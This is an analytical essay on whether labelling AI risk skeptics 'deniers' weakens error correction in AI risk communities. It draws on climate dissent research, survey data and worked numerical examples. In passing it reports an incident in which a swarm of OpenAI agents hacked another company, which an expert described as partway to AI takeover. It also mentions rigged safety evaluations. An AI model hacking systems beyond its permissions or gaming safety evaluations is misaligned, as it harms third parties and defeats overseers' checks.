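# Does calling skeptics "deniers" make AI risk communities worse at finding their own mistakes?

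## What the labels are and what error correction requires

"AI risk denier" is a label for people who reject the idea that artificial intelligence is dangerous. Most people who use it belong to or sympathize with the AI risk community, which consists of researchers, forum writers, funders and campaigners who treat catastrophe from advanced AI as a serious possibility. They borrowed "denier" from older disputes, especially the one over climate change, where it means someone who rejects a risk despite the evidence. "Skeptic" is the neutral word for someone who doubts a risk claim, and it implies nothing about their motive or competence.

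Some of the AI risk community's beliefs about AI are bound to be wrong, and people who doubt them are well placed to find the errors. If calling these people "deniers" gives members a reason to stop listening, the errors may last longer. Defenders of the word reply that some doubters argue in bad faith, and that a community unable to say so will be misled. Others think vocabulary matters little compared with hiring, funding and whose opinions everybody copies. No published study appears to measure how the label affects the accuracy of AI risk estimates. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from the climate debate, experiments on dismissive language, research on dissent, and the community's own record.

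### Estimates that can miss in either direction

A risk estimate is a stated probability, date or size for a harm, or for a step towards it such as a level of AI capability. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in *The Nation*, collects several from the late summer of 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon, on resigning from Anthropic, gave something like a date, saying that industry insiders earnestly believe extinction could come by the end of the decade. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked another company, judged it "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This estimate is closer to a size, though it is hard to say what observation would show that the right figure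 was, for example, 30%.

This kind of vagueness is common. Members of the community often exchange figures for "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. The forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the things the figure might mean: death by AI within five to ten years, death by AI within 80 to 200 years, or death shortly after human-level AI arrives, if it does. Two people can therefore quote the same number and mean very different things. Warnings also spread well beyond the people who first made them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described AI safety groups recruiting science educators and other online creators to spread their message. One of the groups, the British nonprofit ControlAI, helped make videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Once a campaign has spread a guess, revising it in a paper is not enough to correct it.

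An estimate of extinction risk can be too high or too low, and the passage of time does little to show which. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe this decade at 10% and another puts it at 1%. The first expects a safe decade with 90% probability and the second with 99%. An observer who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should, after a safe decade, still give the first about a 48% chance of being right. After a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to correct the estimates. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability can be checked when the date arrives, but for the probabilities that matter most, people have to find mistakes through argument, which requires people who disagree with each other.

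### Noticing, speaking, being heard, changing the estimate

Error correction here means a sequence of four steps. Someone notices a mistake, says so, gets a hearing, and the group's estimate changes.

Suppose a widely repeated figure rests on a survey question that half the respondents misread. Someone first has to check the question, which may never happen if everyone took the figure from a respected colleague without examining the reasons for it (deference). That person then has to speak up, but fear of social or professional consequences can lead to self-censorship, which is keeping a sincere view to oneself. Next, people with some influence over what the group believes have to listen long enough to judge the objection. A label could act most directly at this step, because it gives them a reason not to listen. Finally, the group has to correct the figure, since it can accept an objection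 in conversation and still keep publishing the old number.

If each of the four steps works seven times in ten, independently of the others, the group fixes about 24 mistakes in 100. If a label cuts the third step, listening, to five in ten, the group fixes about 17. But where hardly anyone notices mistakes, or hardly anyone dares mention them, the quality of the listening makes little difference to the result, so the label can be irrelevant. These numbers are invented, and real steps are surely not independent (people who don't expect to be heard are less likely to speak), but the example shows why evidence about one step does not settle the whole question.

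Any damage would also be lopsided, because people who say that a risk estimate is too high get called "deniers", while people in the same community who say it is too low face no penalty.

### Heresy labels

Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, argued in his essay *Heresy* (2022) that some words work by cutting off inquiry. In his account, a heresy differs from an ordinary unpopular opinion in two ways. The charge of heresy takes priority over whether the statement is true, and it outweighs everything else the speaker has done. Someone who calls a remark "x-ist", Graham's placeholder for such labels, does not usually go on to ask whether the remark is correct. Graham offers two signs that such words are not really claims about truth. Whether a statement earns the label often depends on who made it, and people seldom hedge the charge. They say that an argument is "probably" a fallacy but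 not that it is "probably x-ist".

A heresy label, then, is a word that marks a view as a reason to distrust whoever holds it, whether or not the view is true. This is milder than heresy in Graham's sense, which gets people fired. Graham's essay is an argument, not a study. It is about political speech, mainly at American universities, and it deliberately names no specific heresies, so readers cannot test its account against cases.

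"Denier" only partly fits the pattern. Graham's earlier essay *What You Can't Say* suggests finding a period's taboo labels by looking at what people call ideas they disagree with "besides untrue". But calling a claim denial means, among other things, that it is untrue. Someone could check the evidence, find that a claim contradicts it, and apply the word as a verdict. The word also adds a judgment about the speaker, who supposedly had the evidence and refused to accept it. It becomes a heresy label when people apply it before checking the evidence, or when it discredits whatever the person says next. Whether "AI risk denier" is a heresy label therefore depends a good deal on what its users take it to mean, and the definitions have shifted.

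### Where "AI risk denier" comes from

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, dates his first use of the term to a 2015 paper, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*. The paper sorts the ways an AI system might come to do harm and argues that the worst is deliberate malevolent design. It briefly mentions deniers, by which it means critics of AI safety research, citing papers by Loosemore and Waser. These critics argue that the supposed dangers of future AIs depend on how people build them and may never appear. The label did not end the discussion in this case, because Yampolskiy answers that their argument does not apply to systems that someone makes dangerous on purpose. But the label was an odd fit, since the subtitle of Waser's paper, "Simpler, Safer, and Wiser Than 'Friendly AI'", suggests a concern for safety.

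Six years later, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) offered a definition adapted from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. Under this definition, a person is in denial about AI risk if they reject it, dismiss it, or express "unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus" about it. This wording assumes that a consensus exists. As evidence of one, the paper cites open letters with thousands of signatures, industry coalitions, and safety research centers at leading universities. These are good evidence that many informed people want work done on AI safety, but they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, so someone who puts the probability at 1% doesn't contradict them.

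Yampolskiy goes on to restrict the word, so he saw at least part of the difficulty. He calls it "pure denialism" to reject the risks of existing AI systems. He classes doubt about future superintelligent systems as skepticism, on the grounds that the evidence is weaker and nobody can test the safety of a machine that does not exist. By this rule, most people who dispute extinction estimates are skeptics, and so were the "deniers" of 2015, whose objection was about future AIs.

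Yampolskiy does not keep to the rule. Just after describing deniers as an extreme faction that rejects any concern, even about deployed systems, he gives as an example a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. That panel doubted that machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever smarter machines, which is a doubt about future systems. He later introduces a list of objections, many of them about superintelligence, with a remark on the need to understand the "denialists' mindset". He also extends the definition to cover "implicit" denial by people who accept the risk but do not act on it. He calls self-described skeptics smart and ethical, but before he gets to their arguments, he attributes their views to lack of expertise, ignorance of the literature, cognitive bias and conflicts of interest. He also wants people to call out denial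 because he believes it delays safeguards.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with almost the same title as the 2021 paper, separates denialists from skeptics by how much they reject. Denialists dismiss the idea that AI poses dangers, or treat the chance of harm as negligible. Skeptics accept some danger but doubt its extent and ask for more research. The same person can therefore get different labels under the two schemes. Someone who thinks today's chatbots are harmless but fears superintelligence is in denial about existing systems under the 2021 rule and a skeptic under the 2023 one. Someone who sees no danger in any future AI, and offers no view on current systems, is a skeptic under the 2021 rule and a denialist under the 2023 one.

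On paper, the newer distinction is friendlier to skeptics, who are credited with a "more valued and informed perspective". Yet according to its abstract, the survey classifies skeptical views by the type of mistaken thinking behind them, which assumes the views are mistaken. Its introduction refers to revealing the critics' motivations, but the two writers later acknowledge that they cannot in good faith say whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive.

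### From denying risk to denying capability

In a 2023 forum exchange within the AI risk community about what to call the opposite of a "doomer", one participant suggested "deniers", by analogy with climate change, and thought a neutral observer would find it no harsher than "doomer". Another objected that the word implied more evidence than AI risk has, because climate science rests on an enormous number of measurements and the case for AI doom on perhaps a hundred data points. The first participant replied that the claim was only that AI poses a risk of extinction worth treating as a global priority, and that no informed person could reasonably reject it. The objector agreed with that claim but still disliked the word. In this case, at least, proposing the label prompted debate about the evidence rather than suppressing it.

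Other writers applied the vocabulary instead to people who think AI is weak. *Capabilities Denial*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a central topic, uses its title as a name for the claim that AI systems are much less powerful than they are. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote the text following a user's instructions, which the post reproduces. The user wanted it to argue that telling the public these people are science deniers is useful. The intended targets included experts on AI bias, who worry about AI a great deal but for other reasons. One commenter drew a boundary much like Yampolskiy's, arguing that what AI can do is a matter of fact that people can get plainly wrong, but that alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, is still too fuzzy for a scientific consensus.

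Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who has warned about superintelligence for over a decade, brought "AI denialism" to a wider readership in late 2025 with an essay in Big Think and a companion piece in VentureBeat. Both are aimed at commentators who call AI output "slop", say that progress has stalled, or see a financial bubble. Rosenberg argues that people are grieving in advance for the loss of human cognitive supremacy, and that denial is the first stage of grief. The VentureBeat piece also offers evidence of uneven quality. The steady improvement of AI models bears directly on whether progress has stalled. But a survey in which 85% of organizations had raised their AI spending does not show that there is no bubble, because spending also rises in bubbles.

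In January 2026, Richard Stevens, a lawyer, replied in Mind Matters with *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* He accuses Rosenberg of confusing denialism, the rejection of established facts despite strong evidence, with denial, a common reaction to unpleasant news. Showing that people are in denial, he argues, does not prove that they are denialists. Stevens allows that someone who says AI systems never improve would be a denialist, but he says most critics claim nothing of the kind. In his view, the label prejudices readers against critics before they have heard the argument, a fallacy known as poisoning the well. Stevens is a fellow of the Discovery Institute and has written in support of intelligent design, and Yampolskiy had already suggested that people who doubt evolution are more likely to doubt AI risk. Even if Yampolskiy is right, that has no bearing on whether Rosenberg confused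 two words, and discounting Stevens's argument because of his views on evolution would illustrate how a heresy label works.

The political scientist Yascha Mounk extended the charge to the press in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, where he found three degrees of "AI denialism" in mainstream coverage, including articles that portray chatbots as incompetent at basic tasks. By September 2026, Futrelle's headline had applied the word to AI risk again.

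### "Doomer", and who the labels are for

People who think the danger is overblown also have a label for the other side, "AI doomer". *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer page, defines the term as a label, often used as a put-down, for someone concerned about extinction or a comparable catastrophe from AI. The term covers both the view that extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifices to prevent it, which many AI researchers and heads of AI companies share, and the view that extinction is highly probable. A critic who refutes the second view but calls it "doomerism" may leave readers thinking the first has been refuted too. Some people who take the risk seriously also use the word among themselves as shorthand, without hostility.

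A label can end a discussion. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, by Internet of Bugs, tells readers never to debate "AI Doomers", AI accelerationists or employees of AI companies, because they shift the meaning of ambiguous terms when challenged. The complaint about ambiguity has some merit, as the many readings of p(doom) show, but following the advice would keep anyone in these groups from being heard on any point. Other labels attack motives. Cal Newport's *Dear AI Companies* calls alarming publicity from AI companies "doom trolling", a term Newport coined, and finds it hypocritical and cynical. Yampolskiy collected dozens of older insults that skeptics had used against people worried about AI, including "fearmongers", "crypto-religious" and "AI weenies". If "denier" makes people less willing to hear that an estimate is too high, these labels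 should make them less willing to hear that one is too low.

No one seems to have counted how often members of the AI risk community say "denier", but it seems less common among them than "doomer" is among their critics. In a forum discussion of "doomer", one participant imagined critics retorting that the other side had started it with "AI risk deniers". Another couldn't remember seeing the term and asked whether anyone had really used it. Someone replied by citing a meme they half-remembered from Twitter. Much of the recorded usage is also aimed at outsiders, such as journalists, bias researchers and the general public, rather than at colleagues. A label for outsiders could still make a community worse at correcting its mistakes, either because members stop listening to outside criticism or because members with doubts see what doubters get called and keep quiet.

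## The case that the label protects a community's judgment

No community can reconsider every objection each time someone raises it. An objection usually takes less time to make than to answer, and anyone who wants to slow a field down can repeat one that its members have already answered. If people use "denier" to flag such objections, the community can spend its time on better ones, and its risk estimates should improve. Defenders of the word can point to climate science, where repeated objections took up much of some researchers' time.

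### The price of answering everyone

In 1998 the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published a graph of past temperatures in the northern hemisphere, now known as the "hockey stick" for its steep rise in the twentieth century. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, argued first that the graph rested on bad data and then that it was an artifact of the statistics. In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, the philosophers Biddle and Leuschner (2015) judge both arguments badly flawed, the first because it used an incorrect version of the data and the second because it discarded a real pattern as noise.

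Climate scientists soon answered the criticism, but a Wall Street Journal article sympathetic to the critics caught the attention of Joe Barton, a congressman. Barton sent Mann a letter demanding his funding sources, computer code and a detailed account of his work for the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. Mann needed legal advice to reply and complained of a "major time sink". Congress later held hearings. A National Academy of Sciences panel largely upheld the graph, expressing high confidence about the last 400 years and less about earlier ones.

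Biddle and Leuschner conclude that some dissent slows science by taking up researchers' time and making them afraid to state strong conclusions. In *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, Paetkau (2024) describes similar harms and adds that bad-faith dissent can make settled controversies look open.

Bad objections were clearly a heavy burden in this case, but a label would not have spared Mann much of it. Barton chaired a powerful committee, and calling McIntyre a denier would not have made the letter go away. Biddle and Leuschner themselves think scientists ought to respond once politicians and newspapers take up an objection. The label saves time only where members are free to ignore an objector, as they are with a stranger on a forum. Even there, a link to an earlier answer saves nearly as much time and lets the stranger check whether the answer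 deals with the objection.

### Doubt with a purpose

Some people spread doubt to delay regulation or protect profits rather than to find out what is true. The label can also warn a community about them, which a link cannot do. Patient replies may even help these people, since they want a long debate.

In 2018 Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, asked whether skepticism about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could be politicized. Baum distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, from politicized skepticism, which people voice in public for some other purpose. A single statement can do both. The best-known kind of politicized skepticism is the "tobacco strategy", which dates from the 1950s disputes over smoking and cancer. Companies and ideological opponents of regulation promote the idea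 that the science is unresolved so that governments will delay regulating. They usually target officials and the public rather than scientists, so any damage to the experts' own estimates is a side effect.

Baum found that people sometimes used skepticism about superintelligence politically, but far less than skepticism about climate change, according to *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper. Skeptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, and few of them attacked the scholars they disagreed with. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article that quoted a comparison of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher worried about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, but Etzioni added an apology.

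There were hints of other motives. Some AI academics remembered earlier collapses in hype and funding, and may have played down superintelligence to protect their field. The psychologist Steven Pinker's doubts fitted a broader story about human progress. Two other skeptics, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, had an obvious interest in avoiding regulation. But Baum had no evidence of Pinker's motives and acknowledged that one account of Zuckerberg's might be conjecture. Only two of 45 surveyed projects working on artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across many subjects) dismissed the risks.

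These findings are eight years old, and AI companies now have far more money at stake. Baum also expected politicized skepticism to be unusually effective if it took hold. Many of the people best placed to judge the danger are building the technology, and no test can yet settle the question. Both points make manufactured doubt harder to expose, but the lack of a test is also a good reason for honest doubt. Baum said that there was no consensus on superintelligence and that the skeptics might be right.

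A follow-up paper by Baum comes closest to defending labels. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper, recommends creating "reputational costs" for people who spread misinformation about superintelligence. The reasoning is that false claims linger in people's minds even after they accept a correction, so it is better to keep the claims from spreading. Calling someone a denier is an easy way to damage their reputation.

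But somebody first has to know which claims are false. False alarms presumably persist too, and according to the summary, misinformation could also stop people from building a superintelligence that would have prevented some other catastrophe. By that reasoning, people who exaggerate the risk should face consequences too.

### When delay is worse than with climate

Yampolskiy argues for calling out denial because climate denial dangerously delayed governments, and AI may leave less time to recover from such a delay. Yampolskiy compares global warming of a few degrees over a century to a "soft takeoff", in which AI advances from human level to superintelligence over years. In a "hard takeoff" the change would be very quick, equivalent to warming of 100 degrees in a week. A government that wastes ten years on a climate dispute can still cut emissions afterwards, but after a hard takeoff it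 might have no time to act.

If the chance to act could disappear that fast, waiting until every doubter agrees would be reckless. But people can act under uncertainty without calling anyone a denier. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% can support strict safety testing, because 2% is a lot when the loss is so large.

The comparison also assumes a hard takeoff, which skeptics dispute. Yampolskiy's own catalog of their objections includes the claim that a soft takeoff is more likely, which would leave time to prepare. Anyone who cites the hard takeoff as a reason not to hear skeptics out has rejected that objection before hearing it. And if there will be no second chance, the community's own mistakes are also more serious. A community that prepares for the wrong danger would have no time to switch to the right one, so it needs its critics early.

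### Whether skeptics have done the reading

Another defense of the label is that many skeptics don't know the arguments they are rejecting. Yampolskiy makes this charge, and Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers some evidence for it. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics.

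The respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well", and their agreement with nine statements about AI. One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Most respondents (63%) had at most heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

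The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with these ideas, but the tendency was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" was -0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in agreement. Field nevertheless calls the relationship strong in the paper's conclusion.

A few respondents may be responsible for much of it. About a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety, and most of these came from a single fellowship program, in which Field also took part. When rating their agreement that the risks are overstated on a five-point scale, the safety workers averaged 1.57 and academics averaged 3.27. People who work on AI safety know its vocabulary, and they presumably chose the work because they were worried.

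The same goes for everyone else in the survey, because their concern could just as easily have led them to the literature as come from it. People who know what a "rising sign" is probably believe in astrology more than people who don't, but few would conclude that astrology's skeptics need to read more about it. Field did test whether reading changes minds, by randomly assigning respondents a short passage. Some passages warned of danger from advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Views shifted slightly toward concern, but not enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence either way, since only 87 people completed this part and a short passage is a poor substitute for studying the literature. The low response rate adds uncertainty, as people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

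Even if ignorance causes much of the doubt, "denier" is the wrong word, because a person who has never heard of instrumental convergence has not refused to accept it. Explaining the idea would make more sense.

In Field's results, 43% of respondents also agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth therefore agreed with both. The label "denier" would describe these people badly, because they think the usual estimates are too high but the problem is still worth working on. That combination of views makes them good candidates for finding errors in the estimates.

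### Telling harmful dissent from useful dissent

The label would do less damage if its users had a reliable way to identify bad dissent. Biddle and Leuschner argue that motive, the obvious test and the one Baum's distinction depends on, works poorly. Researchers who want money or fame often make real discoveries, and competition for credit can usefully spread them across different approaches. Some climate skeptics sincerely believe what they say. Biddle and Leuschner concede that dissent with purely political or financial motives is probably harmful, but outsiders can seldom show that a particular person has no other motive.

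They propose looking at the research and its consequences instead. Dissent from a hypothesis harms inquiry, in their account, if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates the established standards of its field.
3. The research guards against errors that would hurt producers, at the price of more errors that would hurt the public.
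4. The two kinds of error mostly hurt different people.

They illustrate the second and third conditions with bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles estrogen. In one review, 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link to harmful effects, and none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is particularly insensitive to estrogen. That choice made a false alarm less likely and a missed danger more likely, and it went against toxicologists' practice of testing on animals that respond to the kind of substance being tested.

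Biddle and Leuschner think dissent that fits this description does harm today because think tanks, newspapers and politicians spread it and use it against scientists. But such dissent is not always harmful. Shoddy objections to relativity, for example, waste almost nobody's time, because no powerful group stands to gain from them.

Doubt about extinction from AI plainly meets the first condition, but the second is a problem. Toxicologists have agreed standards for choosing a rat, but no comparable standard exists for estimating the probability that AI kills everyone, so a person who says 1% violates no standard, nor does one who says 50%. The last two conditions fit only partly. AI companies would bear much of the burden of needless regulation, but so would patients waiting for treatments that AI might have helped to find, and an extinction would include the developers. The test works better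 on narrower claims. A company that rigged a safety evaluation so that its model could not fail would be doing much the same as the laboratories that chose the insensitive rat.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, also philosophers, doubt that any such test can work. According to Furman's review of their 2018 book, *The Fight against Doubt*, they argue that every strategy for identifying bad dissent also risks excluding useful disagreement. For example, a rule to ignore people with a financial stake would exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC who had investments in alternative energy.

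Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* sets out specific objections to Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question the safety of childhood vaccines, are arguing against the interests of drug companies, so these cases do not meet the third and fourth conditions. The second condition fails when the two sides disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule, because one group may see signal where another sees noise. The hockey stick dispute was partly a disagreement of this kind.

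Miller points out that the HIV and vaccine examples do not strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner, who never said that all harmful dissent meets their conditions. But a test that misses two of the best-known cases is not much help. Miller's replacement test requires only one of three faults: the dissent came out of a politically illegitimate process, it would distribute the risks of error unfairly, or it uses standards of evidence too strict or too lax to be workable. One of Miller's examples is an industry researcher who fed genetically modified corn to ladybugs and found almost all of them dead after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. When the two sides disagree about the risks themselves, Miller would favor the view more likely to rest on knowledge.

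A different reply to de Melo-Martín and Intemann is that they ask for too much. In a review of *The Fight Against Doubt*, Zamora Bonilla (2020) objects that people manage without strict criteria for most things and recognize cases by their resemblance to earlier ones. This may be the best philosophical support for an informal word like "denier", since people can be wary of scams without being able to define them. But people learn to recognize scams from examples that turned out to be scams. Nobody yet knows how the dispute over extinction from AI will turn out, so there are no settled examples to learn from. Miller's advice to trust the better-supported view has the same problem.

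De Melo-Martín and Intemann recommend worrying less about dissenters and more about trust. In an earlier article, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, they called targeting dissent "misguided and dangerous". In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki suspected mainstream AIDS scientists of racism and turned to dissenting ones, and 330,000 people died avoidable deaths. Had Mbeki trusted the mainstream, they argue, the dissent would not have mattered. Trust takes years to build, so their remedy is less useful when dissent is already influencing policy. Still, it suggests that members of the AI risk community should ask how "denier" sounds to people who have not decided whether to trust them.

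### Companies that warn about their own product

Yampolskiy expected AI developers to behave like tobacco companies. He thought people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on AI would struggle to accept that it is dangerous, and would resist regulation. In Field's survey, respondents from industry were a little more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, averaging 3.57 against 3.27, but fewer than 20 respondents came from industry. The tobacco comparison also doesn't fit some heads of AI companies, who say publicly that their technology could end civilization.

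Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that these warnings about extinction are a new way of avoiding regulation. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organization that reports on automated decision-making. Tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 decided to ask for more research. AI executives, Kayser-Bril argues, instead draw attention to future dangers so that present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small. In March 2023 some of them called for a moratorium on new language models, but none observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the industry's voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

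This sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation, that executives are sincerely worried and keep building because they expect their rivals to. Kayser-Bril has no internal documents showing a plan, and thinks executives more likely noticed the message was working than met to agree on it. The theory also doesn't easily explain people who give something up to issue the warning, as Coxon did by resigning from Anthropic. And a warning can be true even if it is convenient for a company.

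Baum suggested in 2018 that companies might voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their green credentials. If some companies are doing this, the tobacco comparison becomes an argument against the label. Companies would then have a profit motive for exaggerating the risk as well as for casting doubt on it, and calling critics "deniers" would protect the exaggerations.

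The comparison holds up better for harms that have already happened. Kayser-Bril notes that in a March 2026 trial where Meta and YouTube were accused of designing addictive products, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies. In *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, Naomi Oreskes, a historian who co-wrote a well-known book on manufactured doubt, applies the lessons of tobacco to technology companies, including AI companies. Companies gain the most from doubt when they face lawsuits or rules over something specific, so they are most likely to manufacture it about existing harms. Yampolskiy's rule also reserved "pure denialism" for existing systems, but *Capabilities Denial* accuses bias researchers, among others, of denial, even though they document existing harms.

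### Who gets hit

The tobacco industry really did pay for doubt, so tobacco should be the easiest place to use suspicion well. The public health researcher Michael Siegel had testified in support of smoking bans in more than 50 cities, but also criticized anti-smoking groups for making inaccurate claims about secondhand smoke. According to Siegel's paper *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects of secondhand smoke exposure?*, people in the movement responded by calling Siegel a traitor in the pay of tobacco companies. The managers of a prominent tobacco policy mailing list also expelled Siegel. This is one person's account and cannot show how often such accusations were wrong, but this one was aimed at an ally who was trying to correct the movement's exaggerations.

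Living with manufactured doubt may make such mistakes more common. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt*, a paper that builds on Biddle and Leuschner's work, argues that harmful criticism can encourage bad intellectual habits in the people exposed to it. One of those habits could well be treating every critic as if they were paid to cast doubt.

The label can therefore protect a community's judgment only if most of the objections it screens out are bad and the good ones still get through some other way. Someone could check this by collecting uses of "AI risk denier", removing the names, and asking reviewers from both sides whether each objection had merit and whether anyone had already answered it, but no one appears to have done so.

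## The case that the label blocks correction

Critics of the word "denier" can point to four ways it might damage error correction, each at a different step. People who see a flaw may keep quiet. Moderate doubters may leave, so fewer people look for flaws. Members who expect criticism may discount it before they hear it. And because the word covers many kinds of doubt, members may reject a narrow objection that is correct along with broad ones that are wrong.

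An invented case shows how these would work. Ruth, a member of the AI risk community, believes AI could cause human extinction and has made preventing it her job. She checks a popular model that predicts when AI systems will be able to do a year of a programmer's work unaided. In the model, systems can already complete 16-hour tasks, and that length doubles every four months. Seven doublings give 2,048 hours, roughly a working year, so the model predicts the milestone in 28 months. Ruth finds that someone entered several release dates incorrectly. With the right dates, the length doubles every six months, and the milestone is 42 months away.

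Her correction doesn't make the danger less real, but it can change which projects get funded. A funder who trusts the model would reject a three-year safety project because it would finish eight months too late, but by Ruth's figures it would finish with six months to spare.

### Silence

Ruth has to decide whether to tell anyone. Everyone who uses the model would benefit from a better date, but only she risks having colleagues call her a denier. If she keeps quiet and goes on citing the old date, she is doing something close to what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies*. People falsify their preferences when social pressure leads them to express a preference in public that differs from their private one.

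Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea to beliefs about danger in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They describe how a claim can come to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Some people repeat it because they assume others have good grounds for it, and some because they want to stay accepted, but a listener usually can't tell which. So each person who cites the 28-month date to stay accepted makes it look better supported to the next person. Kuran also argues that if people pretend to accept a claim for long enough, acceptance can become genuine. Newcomers to Ruth's community, for example, might never hear that anyone doubted the date.

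The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues that members who know about this pressure should take it into account. In *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* (Joshi, 2022), three engineers look after a dam that local politicians are proud of. All three know that the dam has good materials and a sound structural design, which are two reasons to think it will hold. Each also knows a different reason to think it will break (unusually heavy rain, a defective spillway, or a poorly maintained outlet pipe). If all the reasons carry equal weight, each engineer counts two against one and concludes that the dam is safe. If they pooled their reasons, they would count three against two and conclude that it will break. But nobody wants to cast doubt on the project, so they never share what they know.

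The timeline model could survive in the same way. Ruth knows about the release dates, one colleague may know that the test tasks are tidier than real work, and another that the programmers used for comparison were unusually slow. Each might think the flaw they know about is too small to fight over. Joshi expects people to hold back small objections in particular, because few want to risk stigma over a detail that barely changes the overall picture. Pressure can also discourage people from looking for flaws at all.

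Suppose eight people support the model in a forum thread and two criticize it. If everyone who found the model sound said so, but only one in four of those who found a flaw did, then eight people found a flaw and six of them said nothing. Opinion is evenly split, though the thread makes it look four to one in the model's favor.

This calculation depends on the "one in four", which readers have to guess. Joshi allows that other forces can cancel out the pressure, and status may be one of them in the AI risk community. Ruth might be eager to post on a forum where people gain status by catching errors.

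### Departure

If she does post, she needs other people to check her work. The people most likely to do so are those who already had doubts about short timelines, and some of them may have left the community.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the best-known people in the AI risk community, described how this could happen in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). Physicists can cool a trapped gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, because each takes away more than its share of the energy. Yudkowsky suggested that when a group goes through a crisis, the more skeptical members, who had been restraining the others, tend to leave first. Those who remain are more extreme on average, and without the moderates they may encourage each other.

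Suppose five members of an AI risk community put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 80%, an average of 35%. The one at 5% gets tired of hearing the word "denier" and leaves, which raises the average to 42.5%. The one at 10% now has the lowest estimate and is the obvious next person to be called a denier. After that person leaves too, the average is 53%, a rise of 18 points, although nobody has learned anything about AI or changed their mind. The new average could be closer to the truth, but only by luck, and the group has lost the two people most likely to notice that an estimate was too high.

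Yudkowsky's own evidence is thin. On a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to enhance human beings with technology, a small group of social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them quit and most of those who stayed stopped posting. The list then moved to the left. This is one participant's recollection, and it concerns politics, where people may take offense more easily than over forecasts.

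A more famous example has not held up well. To explain why cults often seem to come back stronger after a prophecy fails, Yudkowsky drew on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a group near Chicago that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood in December 1954. According to the book, the believers became more fervent when neither came. But *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that the leader recanted and the group dissolved. Kelly also cites research finding that the Jehovah's Witnesses, another of Yudkowsky's examples, recruited less after failed predictions. A LessWrong commenter suspected Kelly of overstating the discrepancy, but had read neither the book nor the archives.

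Kelly's findings don't undermine the arithmetic, because doubters can leave first without a failed prophecy. But they do suggest that a group in trouble may lose its believers too and fall apart instead of hardening its views. Which way the average estimate shifts also depends on who finds membership unpleasant. It would fall if the most alarmed members left because their colleagues seemed complacent, but "denier" insults only people with low estimates.

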